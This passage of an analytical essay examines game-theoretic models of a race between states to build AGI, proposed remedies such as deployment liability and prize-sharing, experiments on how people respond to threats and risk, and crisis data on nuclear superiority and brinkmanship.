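A threatener can still influence Tan's racers, but only with a danger that they can avoid by holding back. Suppose, to extend his model, that a rival creates a probability q of a further disaster, which would cost the target W and can happen only if the target deploys. Attempted sabotage that might grow into a war is one possible source. The payoff from leading falls by qW, the payoff from following stays the same, and the preemption threshold becomes

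(I + qW) / π.

If W is 100 and q is 10%, then qW is 10 and the threshold doubles from 20 to 40. As in Schelling's examples, the further disaster can hurt the threatener as badly as the target. It would deter even if everyone suffered it, because it depends on what the target does.

The effect disappears if the same disaster would also follow the rival's deployment. If each state threatens the other in this way but the target still expects its rival to deploy, the target faces a loss of qW whether it leads or follows, and its threshold drops back to 20. Matching threats can restrain both sides only if each believes that the other's threat will work.

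That belief also affects how large the threat must be. If an AGI is worth 200 and D is still 100, deploying it is worth 40 on average. A target that expects its rival to deploy values waiting at −50, so only a threat with an expected loss of more than 90 will stop it. If the target trusts its rival to hold back, it values waiting at 0, and an expected loss just over 40 is enough. With W at 100, the target's critical risk is 90% in the first case and 40% in the second.

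The difference of 50 is the expected loss from the catastrophe. If D were 180, deployment would be worth nothing to the trusting target, so no threat would be needed to stop it from deploying. The target that expects its rival to deploy would still have a critical risk of 90%.

### If the rival might hold back

Tan's result assumes that if one state does not deploy, the other will. Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability r if it holds back itself. With S at 0, the state's threshold is then [I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D]/π. In the running example, with D at 100, the threshold is 20 if the rival is certain to deploy, 30 if r is 90%, 70 if it is 50%, and 120 if the rival is certain to hold back. The preemption and survival thresholds are the two ends of this scale, and the catastrophe has no effect on the threshold only when the rival is certain to deploy.

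Tan's comparison also leaves out a benefit of waiting. He assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following at a single moment, when π is the same for both. A state that waits alone removes no danger in his model, but two states can reduce the danger by waiting together. If both waited until π had risen from 0.5 to 0.75, deploying the AGI worth 60 would bring the leader an average gain of 10 instead of a loss of 30, and the follower's expected loss would fall from 50 to 25.

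*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models a race in which each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of reaching AGI first. If we let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, one country's average payoffs are as follows.

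| Own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

In the right-hand column, c appears in both rows, so Tan's cancellation applies and a country gains 24 by accelerating, however large the danger is. In the left-hand column, c falls only on a country that accelerates, so a country does better to keep to the baseline once c is above 24. In general, mutual restraint is stable if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual acceleration is also stable, so enough danger makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

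Which of the two happens depends on how much the countries trust each other, and they need less trust when the danger is greater. In this example, a country should keep to the baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 1 − 24/c. That limit is 20% when c is 30 and 90% when c is 240.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a race that continues over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Countries can then deter each other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate in response, if they can detect cheating. The prospect of future rounds becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI comes closer, which is the stage Tan has in mind. He replied that the RAND study describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the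 race has started and the rival is already accelerating. The two models are mathematically compatible but differ over whether the rival can still be deterred.

Adding more ways to compete does not necessarily help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China. In the model, cooperation brings the most growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

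A state might even reduce the danger by pausing alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses to make its AI safe falls behind but may still win. If the states are evenly matched, the one that pauses alone wins about 18% of the time, even under the assumptions in their examples that most favour racing. The risk of catastrophe therefore falls from 15% to about 12%.

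Let C be the loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning safely. By their formulas, a mutual pause between these states is stable once C is above about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning an equal contest, then once C reaches about 1, it should pause whatever its rival does. The state behind will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7. When C is between these two values, the leader stops, and only the weaker state, which has little to lose by gambling, needs deterring.

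These results depend on treating slow, safe development as a pause. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, pausing against a rival who was sure to race would remove none of the danger, and no value of C would make it worthwhile. Roussel and colleagues therefore avoid Tan's conclusion by giving the cautious state some influence over which AI arrives first.

### The case against racing

If a rival has not yet decided whether to race, a state has to consider how its own decision would affect the rival's. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the game they think advocates of racing have in mind. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. With these scores, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The philosophers argue that most of the scores are wrong,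 though they intend them only to rank the outcomes.

The score for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1. Racing would increase the risks of losing control of AI, preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the alignment problem would leave most of these dangers in place. A race would also weaken safety research, much of which consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. The tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

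They cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not achieve dominance. Rivals could steal the leading model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not be enough to overpower anyone. In Tan's model, this would give the follower a larger share, S. If S is 0.3 instead of 0, the preemption threshold rises from 20 to 50.

Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to allow for the benefits of cooperation. Each state now does best to hold back if its rival does, but if the rival races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race whatever happened. They deny that any state faces such a rival, and warn that a state that races on the assumption that it does may make the assumption true by convincing its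 rival that restraint is hopeless.

In 2025 they saw no full race between states, pointing to modest government spending on frontier AI and the free movement of researchers. More recently, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also quote President Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so these three works should not count as independent opinions.

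Tan thinks events support his argument, because the United States and China sped up their work in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But leaders who doubted the warnings, or who valued the prize very highly, would have done the same. Rendall and colleagues consider it likely that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If so, policymakers think D is small, and the fact that it cancels out doesn't explain why they sped up. Roussel and colleagues' evidence for growing caution is weak too. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, but a government gives up far less by founding an institute than by pausing AI development.

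A limited AI disaster would be a better test. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and that it would speed up any state that thought itself safer than its rival. Under the RAND formula, however, the same event could make restraint stable by raising the perceived value of c.

### Making the leader pay or share

Tan's first remedy is to impose a cost on the leader that the follower does not bear. A regulator would require a developer to deposit money with an independent custodian, and the developer would lose it by deploying an AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit has to be at stake before any catastrophe, since nobody might be left to collect it afterwards. It works like the conditional danger qW, except that the developer risks losing money instead of risking war.

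Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, because a planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice. With D at 100, such a planner would wait until AGI was worth 220. A liability of 200, payable only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, raises the leader's threshold to the same level. A liability of 100 on the same terms raises it to 120, the top of the original suicide region. In Tan's text, but not in his formula, the developer forfeits the money for any uncertified deployment, whether or not harm follows. The penalty is then certain, so 100 would be enough to raise the threshold to 220.

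Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still raise the threshold somewhat, and it could be large enough to cover disasters that civilisation would survive. But he admits that a leader might willingly forfeit the money for total dominance.

A government could impose such a rule on companies within its borders, but no higher authority could impose it on the United States or China. Those two countries would have to place the money beyond their own reach in advance, or other states would have to threaten penalties they could carry out against a country about to become much stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour enforceable agreements, suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist.

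The second remedy is to share the prize, which makes losing less terrible. In the same example, a follower's share of about 45% raises the preemption threshold to 220. As D grows, the required share approaches one half, the share at which neither state gains anything by going first. Tan has in mind a treaty version of the "windfall clause", a proposal for distributing the profits of advanced AI.

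This remedy adds no danger, and it addresses the fear of losing that drives the race. But it requires the winner to share after it has already won. Tan sets S near 0 because he expects the winner to dominate the loser completely, and a state with that much power could refuse to share. A promise to share would be more believable if the follower kept some means of retaliation or received its share in advance, for example through joint ownership of the project. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but the states would need to trust such a commitment before the AGI existed.

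Both remedies require states to know what their rivals are building. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a state that sees its rival is years from AGI has time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that teams who knew more about one another's capabilities could take greater risks. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a state that saw it was losing would have less reason to make a desperate last attempt to win.

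## Experiments on how people respond to shared danger

In the models described so far, leaders know what they want and compare the odds. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when a danger threatens both them and someone else. The experiments also bear on an older dispute about whether Schelling's threat can work while leaders keep control of their weapons.

### Who takes the last step

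Powell raised the objection in 1985. If each side has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, all-out war is suicidal, and a rational leader will refuse to start one however badly a crisis has gone. A limited strike will therefore stay limited, and two warships can collide without anyone launching a missile. Disaster can follow only from an irrational decision, which Powell thought implausible. He concluded that "there is nothing to be left to chance".

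Pauly and McDermott agree that a leader usually has to make the final decision, but they argue that chance still plays a part. In their version of Schelling's mountain, the slope has ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on one of them, perhaps injured, and can then climb back up or jump. Nobody, including the climber, can be sure what a frightened, humiliated or furious person will do there. The other side has reason to give way because it cannot rule out a terrible choice.

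They trace this uncertainty to three sources. An accident forces a leader to decide how to respond. The leader may then lose self-control or misread the enemy. Others, such as local commanders, allies or the enemy, may also escalate without the leader's consent.

This answers Powell only if such lapses are likely enough to frighten an opponent. Pauly and McDermott support their case with general findings from psychology and historical examples, but do not estimate how often a leader would choose nuclear war in anger. A one-in-a-thousand chance would not make a target back down if its critical risk is 10%.

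### When the target is the volatile side

The same three mechanisms apply to the target but cause different problems. Leaders tend to overrate their control over events, so a target may have little fear of an accident that he would handle badly. Suppose a threatener sends ships on patrols that carry a 10% chance of a collision, and the target is so quick-tempered that nine collisions in ten would lead to war. The patrols then carry a 9% risk of war. If the target believes he would stay calm nine times out of ten, he perceives a risk of only 1%, one-ninth of the risk the threatener is running.

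Emotion can also change how much risk the target will accept. According to research that Pauly and McDermott cite, angry people take more risks and feel more confident of winning, while frightened people expect the worst and grow cautious. A threat that frightens the target therefore lowers his critical risk, and one that enrages him raises it. The threatener cannot choose which emotion the threat will provoke. In 1576 unpaid Spanish soldiers sacked Antwerp, and the massacre so angered the Low Countries that they put aside their quarrels and united against Spain.

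A target may also want to comply but be unable to make his own side obey. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that leaders tend to see an adversary as more united than it is. A threatener who makes this mistake will assume that a disobedient commander is following his government's orders and add pressure, although the government cannot stop the danger by giving in.

Pauly and McDermott's account of Fort William Henry shows how the same lack of control that makes a threat believable can also make the threatener's assurances unreliable. In 1757 the French general Montcalm warned the fort's British garrison that once his guns opened fire he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The garrison held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. Many of the allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and felt that the French terms had cheated them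 of it. Some attacked the departing column, causing dozens of casualties.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

People differ in their appetite for risk, but prospect theory predicts that almost anyone will gamble more when the alternative is a certain loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based the theory on answers to simple questions. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), 80% of their subjects preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. Most subjects chose the option with the worse average outcome both times, since the gamble averaged a gain of 3,200 pounds in the first case and a loss of 3,200 in the second.

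In their best-known experiment, published in 1981 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman changed only the wording of a choice about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. The other group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% took the certain one.

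Both results have been replicated, though with smaller effects. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions and found nearly all the original patterns, some of them weaker.

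A target who sees compliance as a loss faces a choice like the one between losing 3,000 for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 4,000. Compliance is the certain loss, and defiance is the gamble, which offers a chance of losing nothing. Someone who cared only about the average loss would have a critical risk of 75% and would refuse the gamble above that level, yet 92% of the subjects gambled at 80%.

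Loss frames may not always defeat brinkmanship. Kahneman and Tversky also offered a choice between losing 5 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. 83% took the certain loss, which they explained by a tendency to give very small probabilities too much weight. Schelling's preferred threat, a small risk of an enormous disaster, looks more like this second problem. This evidence suggests that a loss frame makes a target bolder when compliance seems nearly as bad as the disaster, but that even a tiny risk may persuade him when compliance seems far less bad.

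Japan's leaders in 1941 were in the first position. Pauly and McDermott note that they knew the attack on Pearl Harbor was a tremendous risk but thought it was their best chance of survival. General Hideki Tojo had argued that "sometimes a man has to jump, with his eyes closed" from the veranda of a famous temple.

In experiments, the researcher describes a choice in terms of gains or losses, but a ruler frames his own choices. A leader seeking AI dominance could see his project as a chance to pull ahead or as the only way to avoid being dominated by a rival. Prospect theory predicts that he would take more risks in the second case, but anyone threatening him would have to find out which view he held.

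### Danger from people and danger from chance

The disease problem involves no opponents. In *Social Risk Effects*, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2021) studied a situation closer to a crisis, using a version of chicken. In this game, each player gains by holding firm if the other gives way, but both suffer if neither does. The researchers recruited 3,982 Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs.

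Each player chose a cautious action worth $1 or a bold one worth $3. If both chose the bold action, both got nothing. The computer also drew a ball from an urn of 20 red and 80 green balls, and if it was red, both players got nothing, whatever they had chosen. Players learned in advance that about 40% of people chose the bold action.

At those odds, the bold action paid $1.44 on average and the cautious one 80 cents. A player who cared only about the average payoff should have been bold unless the chance of meeting another bold player was above two-thirds. Only 41.5% of players were bold, so most people gave way at a danger well below the critical risk implied by the payoffs alone.

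When a computer program replaced the other player and chose boldly as often, the share of bold players rose to 50%. Diekert and colleagues interpret the difference as a special reluctance to run risks that come from other people. Kindness could also contribute, since a bold player facing a program has no human partner to ruin.

According to the race models, a danger that strikes whatever one does should not affect the choice. The urn provides a small test of this idea. In trials before the main experiment, the economists used urns with 10%, 20% and 40% red balls. The share of bold players was 47%, 38% and 36% respectively, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This agrees with the theory, but with only 280 people, the trials could have missed a modest effect.

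Everyone then played a second round with a new partner, under the same odds. Some players changed their choice, although nothing in the first round gave them a reason to. Of the bold players who had lost their money to a red ball, 19.4% switched to the cautious action, compared with 36.6% of those who had lost it because the other person was also bold. When the partner was a computer, the figures were 20.1% and 19.7%.

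In another version, players stated a preference in the first round, but the computer made all of them act boldly. Those who had wanted to be bold resemble a target who accepts danger willingly. In the next round, 7.7% of them chose caution after losing to a red ball, compared with 33.3% after losing to another person's boldness.

People who take risks by choice thus seem to learn little from bad luck and somewhat more from a clash with an opponent. Even after such a clash, about two-thirds of the bold players stayed bold. If this carried over to crises, a leader would learn less from a near-disaster he could put down to a faulty radar than from one he blamed on the other side's determination. The evidence has weak points. Some comparisons probably involve only a few dozen people. And in a version with assigned actions and a computer partner, the source of the loss made a difference among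 players who had preferred caution, although no other person was involved.

### Resisting because of the threat

Unlike the bold player in the Heidelberg game, a threatener makes demands, and people may refuse a demand even when they would have done the same thing unasked. Psychologists call this reactance. Rosenberg and Siegel (2018), in *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory*, describe it as a motive to restore a freedom that has been threatened or taken away.

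Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman applied the idea to international politics in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2022). Their survey experiments compared responses to coercive threats with responses to otherwise identical situations without coercion. People were more inclined to stand firm when someone was trying to coerce them. The downsides of standing firm were the same in both cases, so a model based only on those downsides would predict no difference.

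In the earlier calculations, reactance would lower the value of compliance. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise a risk-neutral target's critical risk from 50% to 60%.

A threat then makes defiance less attractive by adding a risk, and compliance less attractive by causing resentment. If the resentment is fixed at 0.1, a threat carrying a 5% risk pushes the target towards defiance, while one carrying a 20% risk still pushes him towards compliance. This complicates Schelling's advice to begin with small risks, since the smallest threats would be the most likely to backfire. The problem would disappear if resentment grew in proportion to the threat and stayed smaller than the risk. Powers and Altman's comparison shows that reactance exists, but not how it grows with the threat.

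Other motives could produce the same defiance. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) suggest in *Coercion and Provocation* that a threat puts the target's honour and reputation at stake. They also consider other explanations, for example that a threat may reveal something new about the threatener's character or strength, or that the target may have been more determined all along than observers supposed. Researchers can rarely distinguish between these explanations using historical cases, which is why Dafoe and his colleagues used survey experiments.

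A threatener can respond to resistance without increasing the danger, but the right response depends on why the ruler resists. If he is protecting his reputation, he might yield to a private threat that lets him present the retreat as his own idea. If the threat has convinced him that the threatener is more hostile than he thought, secrecy will not help, and he needs reassurance.

### Nuclear threats made by machine

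If doubts about a leader's final choice weaken a threat, one answer is to take that choice away from him. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, but it still left the launch to an officer in a bunker. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether people would find a nuclear threat more believable if a computer would carry it out.

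Their scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he will make the decision himself. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically when Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the system is switched on.

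The political scientists ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to one of the two versions. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people and milder wording, which left out a sentence giving the computer the final decision. In October 2024 they showed both versions, in random order, to 117 British Members of Parliament. The table shows the effect of automation in each sample.

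| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No clear change | 9 points lower | No clear change |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed an attack when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both samples, but clearly reduced support for an attack in only one. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but were less willing to attack when a computer was in charge. With 117 MPs, a difference of nine points is ten or eleven people.

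Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the chance of nuclear war when a machine was involved, and an uncertain chance may be more frightening than a familiar one of the same size. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from such an unusual threat. If the second explanation is right, the threat works by reducing the political damage from complying, so it might have little effect on a ruler who does not answer to voters.

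Members of the public in the first sample thought automation increased the danger by about the same amount whether or not NATO attacked. The earlier calculations showed that a danger gives a target little reason to comply if complying does not remove it. Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if respondents assumed that Russia would switch the system off after the crisis. Respondents may also have been reacting out of dread. A computer with nuclear weapons could easily feel uncontrollable, and Pauly and McDermott cite research by the psychologist Paul Slovic showing that people fear such dangers most.

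*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, also compares explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer one. All participants first read a warning from Putin to NATO not to attack, which did not mention nuclear weapons. After this warning, 35% of the first public sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and 54% supported an attack. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56% thought this and 45% supported an attack. The MPs moved in the same direction but by less, raising their estimate of the danger from about 34% to 39%.

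Open threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for a large rise in military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation made no clear difference to any of these, perhaps because an open nuclear threat had already shifted opinion about as far as it could. The MPs did not answer these questions. A country that makes such a threat might therefore win the immediate crisis but face a better-armed opponent in the next one.

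The comparison with the vague warning is less reliable than the one between Putin and the computer, because respondents always read the vague warning first. Some of the change could come from thinking about the crisis a second time.

### Leaders who seem mad

A leader can also make a reckless choice seem possible by appearing irrational. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, tested this strategy in five survey experiments. A reputation for madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly reduced support at home, which could offset some of the gains. Schwartz regards these results as clearer support for the strategy than most earlier research had found, including observational work on real leaders' reputations.

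Those domestic costs should matter most to a leader whom voters or colleagues can remove. A dictator might escape many of them and keep the bargaining advantage. But in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a talk at the business school CEIBS, the speaker argued that apparent madness makes threats more believable and promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. The difficulty of making believable promises may be worse for a dictator.

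This limits what a threatener can achieve by seeming mad when the target is already willing to run great risks. If the target is holding out because he fears an attack, a threatener who seems mad confirms that fear. Automation could in principle avoid this, since a machine might be programmed to launch only if the target crossed a stated line, but the British public did not trust a machine to do so.

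### From volunteers to rulers

These experiments show how ordinary people and one group of legislators respond to threats and gambles, but none included a ruler who accepts catastrophe. We can learn different things from each kind of sample.

The students and online workers made choices in a controlled setting, so the experiments can identify what changed their behaviour. In the Heidelberg game, the same loss had different effects depending on who or what had caused it, which no historical case could show as clearly. But the players stood to lose only $3, so their behaviour is better evidence that people distinguish between sources of danger than it is of how much danger a head of government would accept.

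Surveys of the public are useful because, in a democracy, public opinion can make it easier or harder for a government to back down. The British results therefore bear on what a prime minister could do without losing public support. They are much less informative about a ruler who controls the press and cannot be voted out.

The MPs are closer to the people who make such decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public. The effects on the two groups did not differ in direction in over 98% of the pairs, and did not differ in size in almost 90%. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that framing strongly affected sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. However, other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in their support for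 nuclear use. An MP answering a questionnaire is also under none of the pressure, exhaustion or anger on which Pauly and McDermott's argument depends.

Even an experiment on a perfect sample of today's leaders would measure only an average effect, which does not show how many of them would never give way. If a threat persuades nine more people in every hundred to give way, there might be two others who would never do so, or forty. Leaders who reach the late stages of a confrontation are also unusual. In Dixit and colleagues' model of the missile crisis, most of those who would ever concede have done so by then, whereas a survey measures everyone at the start. Politics may have selected for boldness even earlier, since narcissism is more common among leaders than among other people, and Pauly and McDermott link it to an exaggerated sense of control.

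The published averages do not show whether the defiant respondents accepted the danger or doubted it. After an open nuclear threat, 56% of the first British sample expected Russia to carry it out and 45% wanted NATO to attack, but these could be almost entirely different people. Schwartz and Horowitz found that doubt explains part of the defiance, since people who thought the threat less believable were more willing to attack. Deterring a target that doubts the threat requires better evidence of the danger, but that evidence would not deter a target that believes the threat and attacks anyway.

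Their data could separate the two, because everyone in the first sample answered the same questions after the vague warning, before learning whether Putin or a computer would decide. A researcher could pick out those who already expected a nuclear strike and still supported an attack, and compare how they responded to the two kinds of threat. They would be ordinary citizens answering a questionnaire, but they would resemble a risk-acceptant ruler more than the average respondent does.

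## Crisis data on resolve and reputations for madness

Records of past crises show how rulers behaved when their own countries were in danger. Political scientists have searched these records for evidence that the better-armed side wins, or that seeming mad helps a leader. But the threats in these crises were not randomly assigned, as they would be in an experiment, and a crisis usually begins only when both sides have already shown some willingness to run risks.

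### Does the better-armed side win?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, added the size of each side's arsenal to the theory of brinkmanship. He reasoned that a state with a larger nuclear arsenal than its opponent's would expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. In Powell's formula, the state from the missile-defence example, which would lose 9 in a disaster, has a resolve of 10%. If superiority reduced that loss to 4, its resolve would rise to 20%.

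Kroenig tested the theory on 52 nuclear crisis dyads, pairs of nuclear-armed states in a crisis, from the International Crisis Behavior data set. He counted a state as winning if it achieved its goals. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents won more often, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for the way states select themselves into crises. He also found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake tends to win.

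Kroenig's sample is smaller than it looks because each dispute appears twice, once from each side. Higgins, in *Survivability not superiority*, describes the same data as 26 disputes between 1946 and 2001. Kroenig's result fits the theory that superiority makes states bolder, but because he measured arsenals rather than resolve, it does not show how much risk any leader was willing to run.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats, which are demands, backed by military force, for a change in the status quo. The threats date from 1918 to 2001, and most were made by states without nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force.

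*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of a book on nuclear threats, reports that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. When nuclear-armed states threatened countries without nuclear weapons, they succeeded 16% of the time. The book also covers 348 territorial disputes, in which nuclear-armed states won concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%.

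The nuclear states had only ten successes, and three of them came from one event, in which the United States, Britain and France each demanded that Serbian forces withdraw their heavy artillery from around Sarajevo. Counting these as one success lowers the nuclear success rate from 20% to about 17%. Another success was the restoration of Haiti's elected president in 1994, in which nuclear weapons can hardly have mattered.

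Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats are hard to believe because a nuclear strike cannot seize territory or free hostages, and would do the attacker serious political and economic harm. They also argue that a challenger usually has less at stake than its target, because the challenger wants something new while the target is defending what it has. If people gamble more to avoid losses, as prospect theory predicts, the ordinary target of a compellent threat is already more willing to run risks than the state threatening it.

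### Why the two studies disagree

In an online reply, Kroenig (2013) argued that the rival study's data must be faulty. Some of its models implied that weaker states are better at coercion than stronger ones, which he called bizarre. In 10 of the 29 models he counted in the study's appendix, having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chance of success.

This pattern could appear even in accurate data, because strong states may demand more than weak ones. Success rates measure bargaining power only if states make similar demands. If a strong state demands a whole province and a weak one demands a fishing ground, both might succeed a third of the time even though the strong state has much more bargaining power.

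The two studies also count different things as success. A state can win one of Kroenig's crises by keeping what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. This matters for the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1962, when the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and was also defending the existing arrangement. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the American success to its defensive position, but the outcome alone does not show which advantage mattered more.

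It can even be unclear which state is threatening which. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the 2017 book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley questioned whether some findings depend on which state the researchers call the challenger. His example was the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but the Soviet Union had changed the status quo by sending them.

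More recent work gives superiority a smaller role than Kroenig did. *Threading the Needle* proposes that it mainly helps a target with weak conventional forces and a much larger nuclear arsenal than its challenger. Such a state makes nuclear threats as a last resort because it is losing, not because its arsenal has made it bold. Using a formal model, Debs (2026) found in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* that a stronger arsenal clearly improves a state's security only in narrow circumstances. In other circumstances, a stronger arsenal may win the state better terms, but only by raising the risk of disaster. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and rejects the case for superiority as incoherent in theory and selective in its use of history.

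### When loss of control matters

Both studies average over many kinds of crisis, and Schelling's threat should work in only some of them. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises into four types based on two features. One is whether either side could gain by using nuclear weapons first, for example because its arsenal might not survive an attack. The other is how much control leaders have over escalation. They have less when commanders can launch weapons on their own, when neither side knows what would provoke the other, when conventional forces might attack nuclear ones, or when leaders cannot easily talk to each other.

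| Type of crisis | Reason to strike first | Control over escalation | Main nuclear danger | What tends to decide the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability–instability | Weak | Strong | Very little | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Strong | Deliberate first use | Conventional forces, then nuclear ones as the crisis escalates | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
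| Brinkmanship | Weak | Weak | Uncontrolled escalation | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Weak | Both | Nuclear forces | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

Schelling's threat depends on a danger that leaders do not fully control, so it should have little force in the first two types. At Doklam, India and China deployed hundreds of troops over disputed land in the Himalayas, but neither side much feared nuclear war. Both countries had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and neither kept any near the border, so a threat to let matters get out of hand would not have been very convincing.

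A firestorm crisis involves plenty of uncontrolled danger, but that danger is hard to use for bargaining. Each side has reason to fear an early nuclear strike and to act before the other does. Signals are difficult to send and read, and a step meant to raise the risk slightly could look like the start of an attack. A threat is most likely to backfire in this kind of crisis by hastening the act it was meant to prevent.

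The brinkmanship type therefore suits Schelling's threat best. Bell and Macdonald expect it to be less common than the stability–instability type, because leaders enter safer crises more readily. If so, a data set that pools all nuclear crises will contain many in which shared danger had little effect on the result. Such a data set could show no overall effect even if brinkmanship worked in the few crises that suited it.

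The Kargil war shows that a state that accepts risk can still lose. In spring 1999, Pakistani troops and guerrillas crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied positions on the Indian side. Pakistan had a weaker army than India and had threatened to use nuclear weapons first if Indian forces advanced into Pakistani territory. India took the warning seriously. When the army chief told Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee that a second front might be necessary, a shocked Vajpayee reminded him that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. The government forbade its aircraft to cross the line and accepted heavier casualties as a result.

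India then pushed the intruders back with conventional force, and Pakistan withdrew in July when it was close to defeat. Bell and Macdonald think the balance of resolve probably favoured Pakistan, so resolve does not explain the outcome. Pakistan's threat limited the war, but its willingness to run risks could not save positions its troops were unable to hold. India succeeded by denial, defeating the incursion without having to frighten Pakistan more than Pakistan frightened it.

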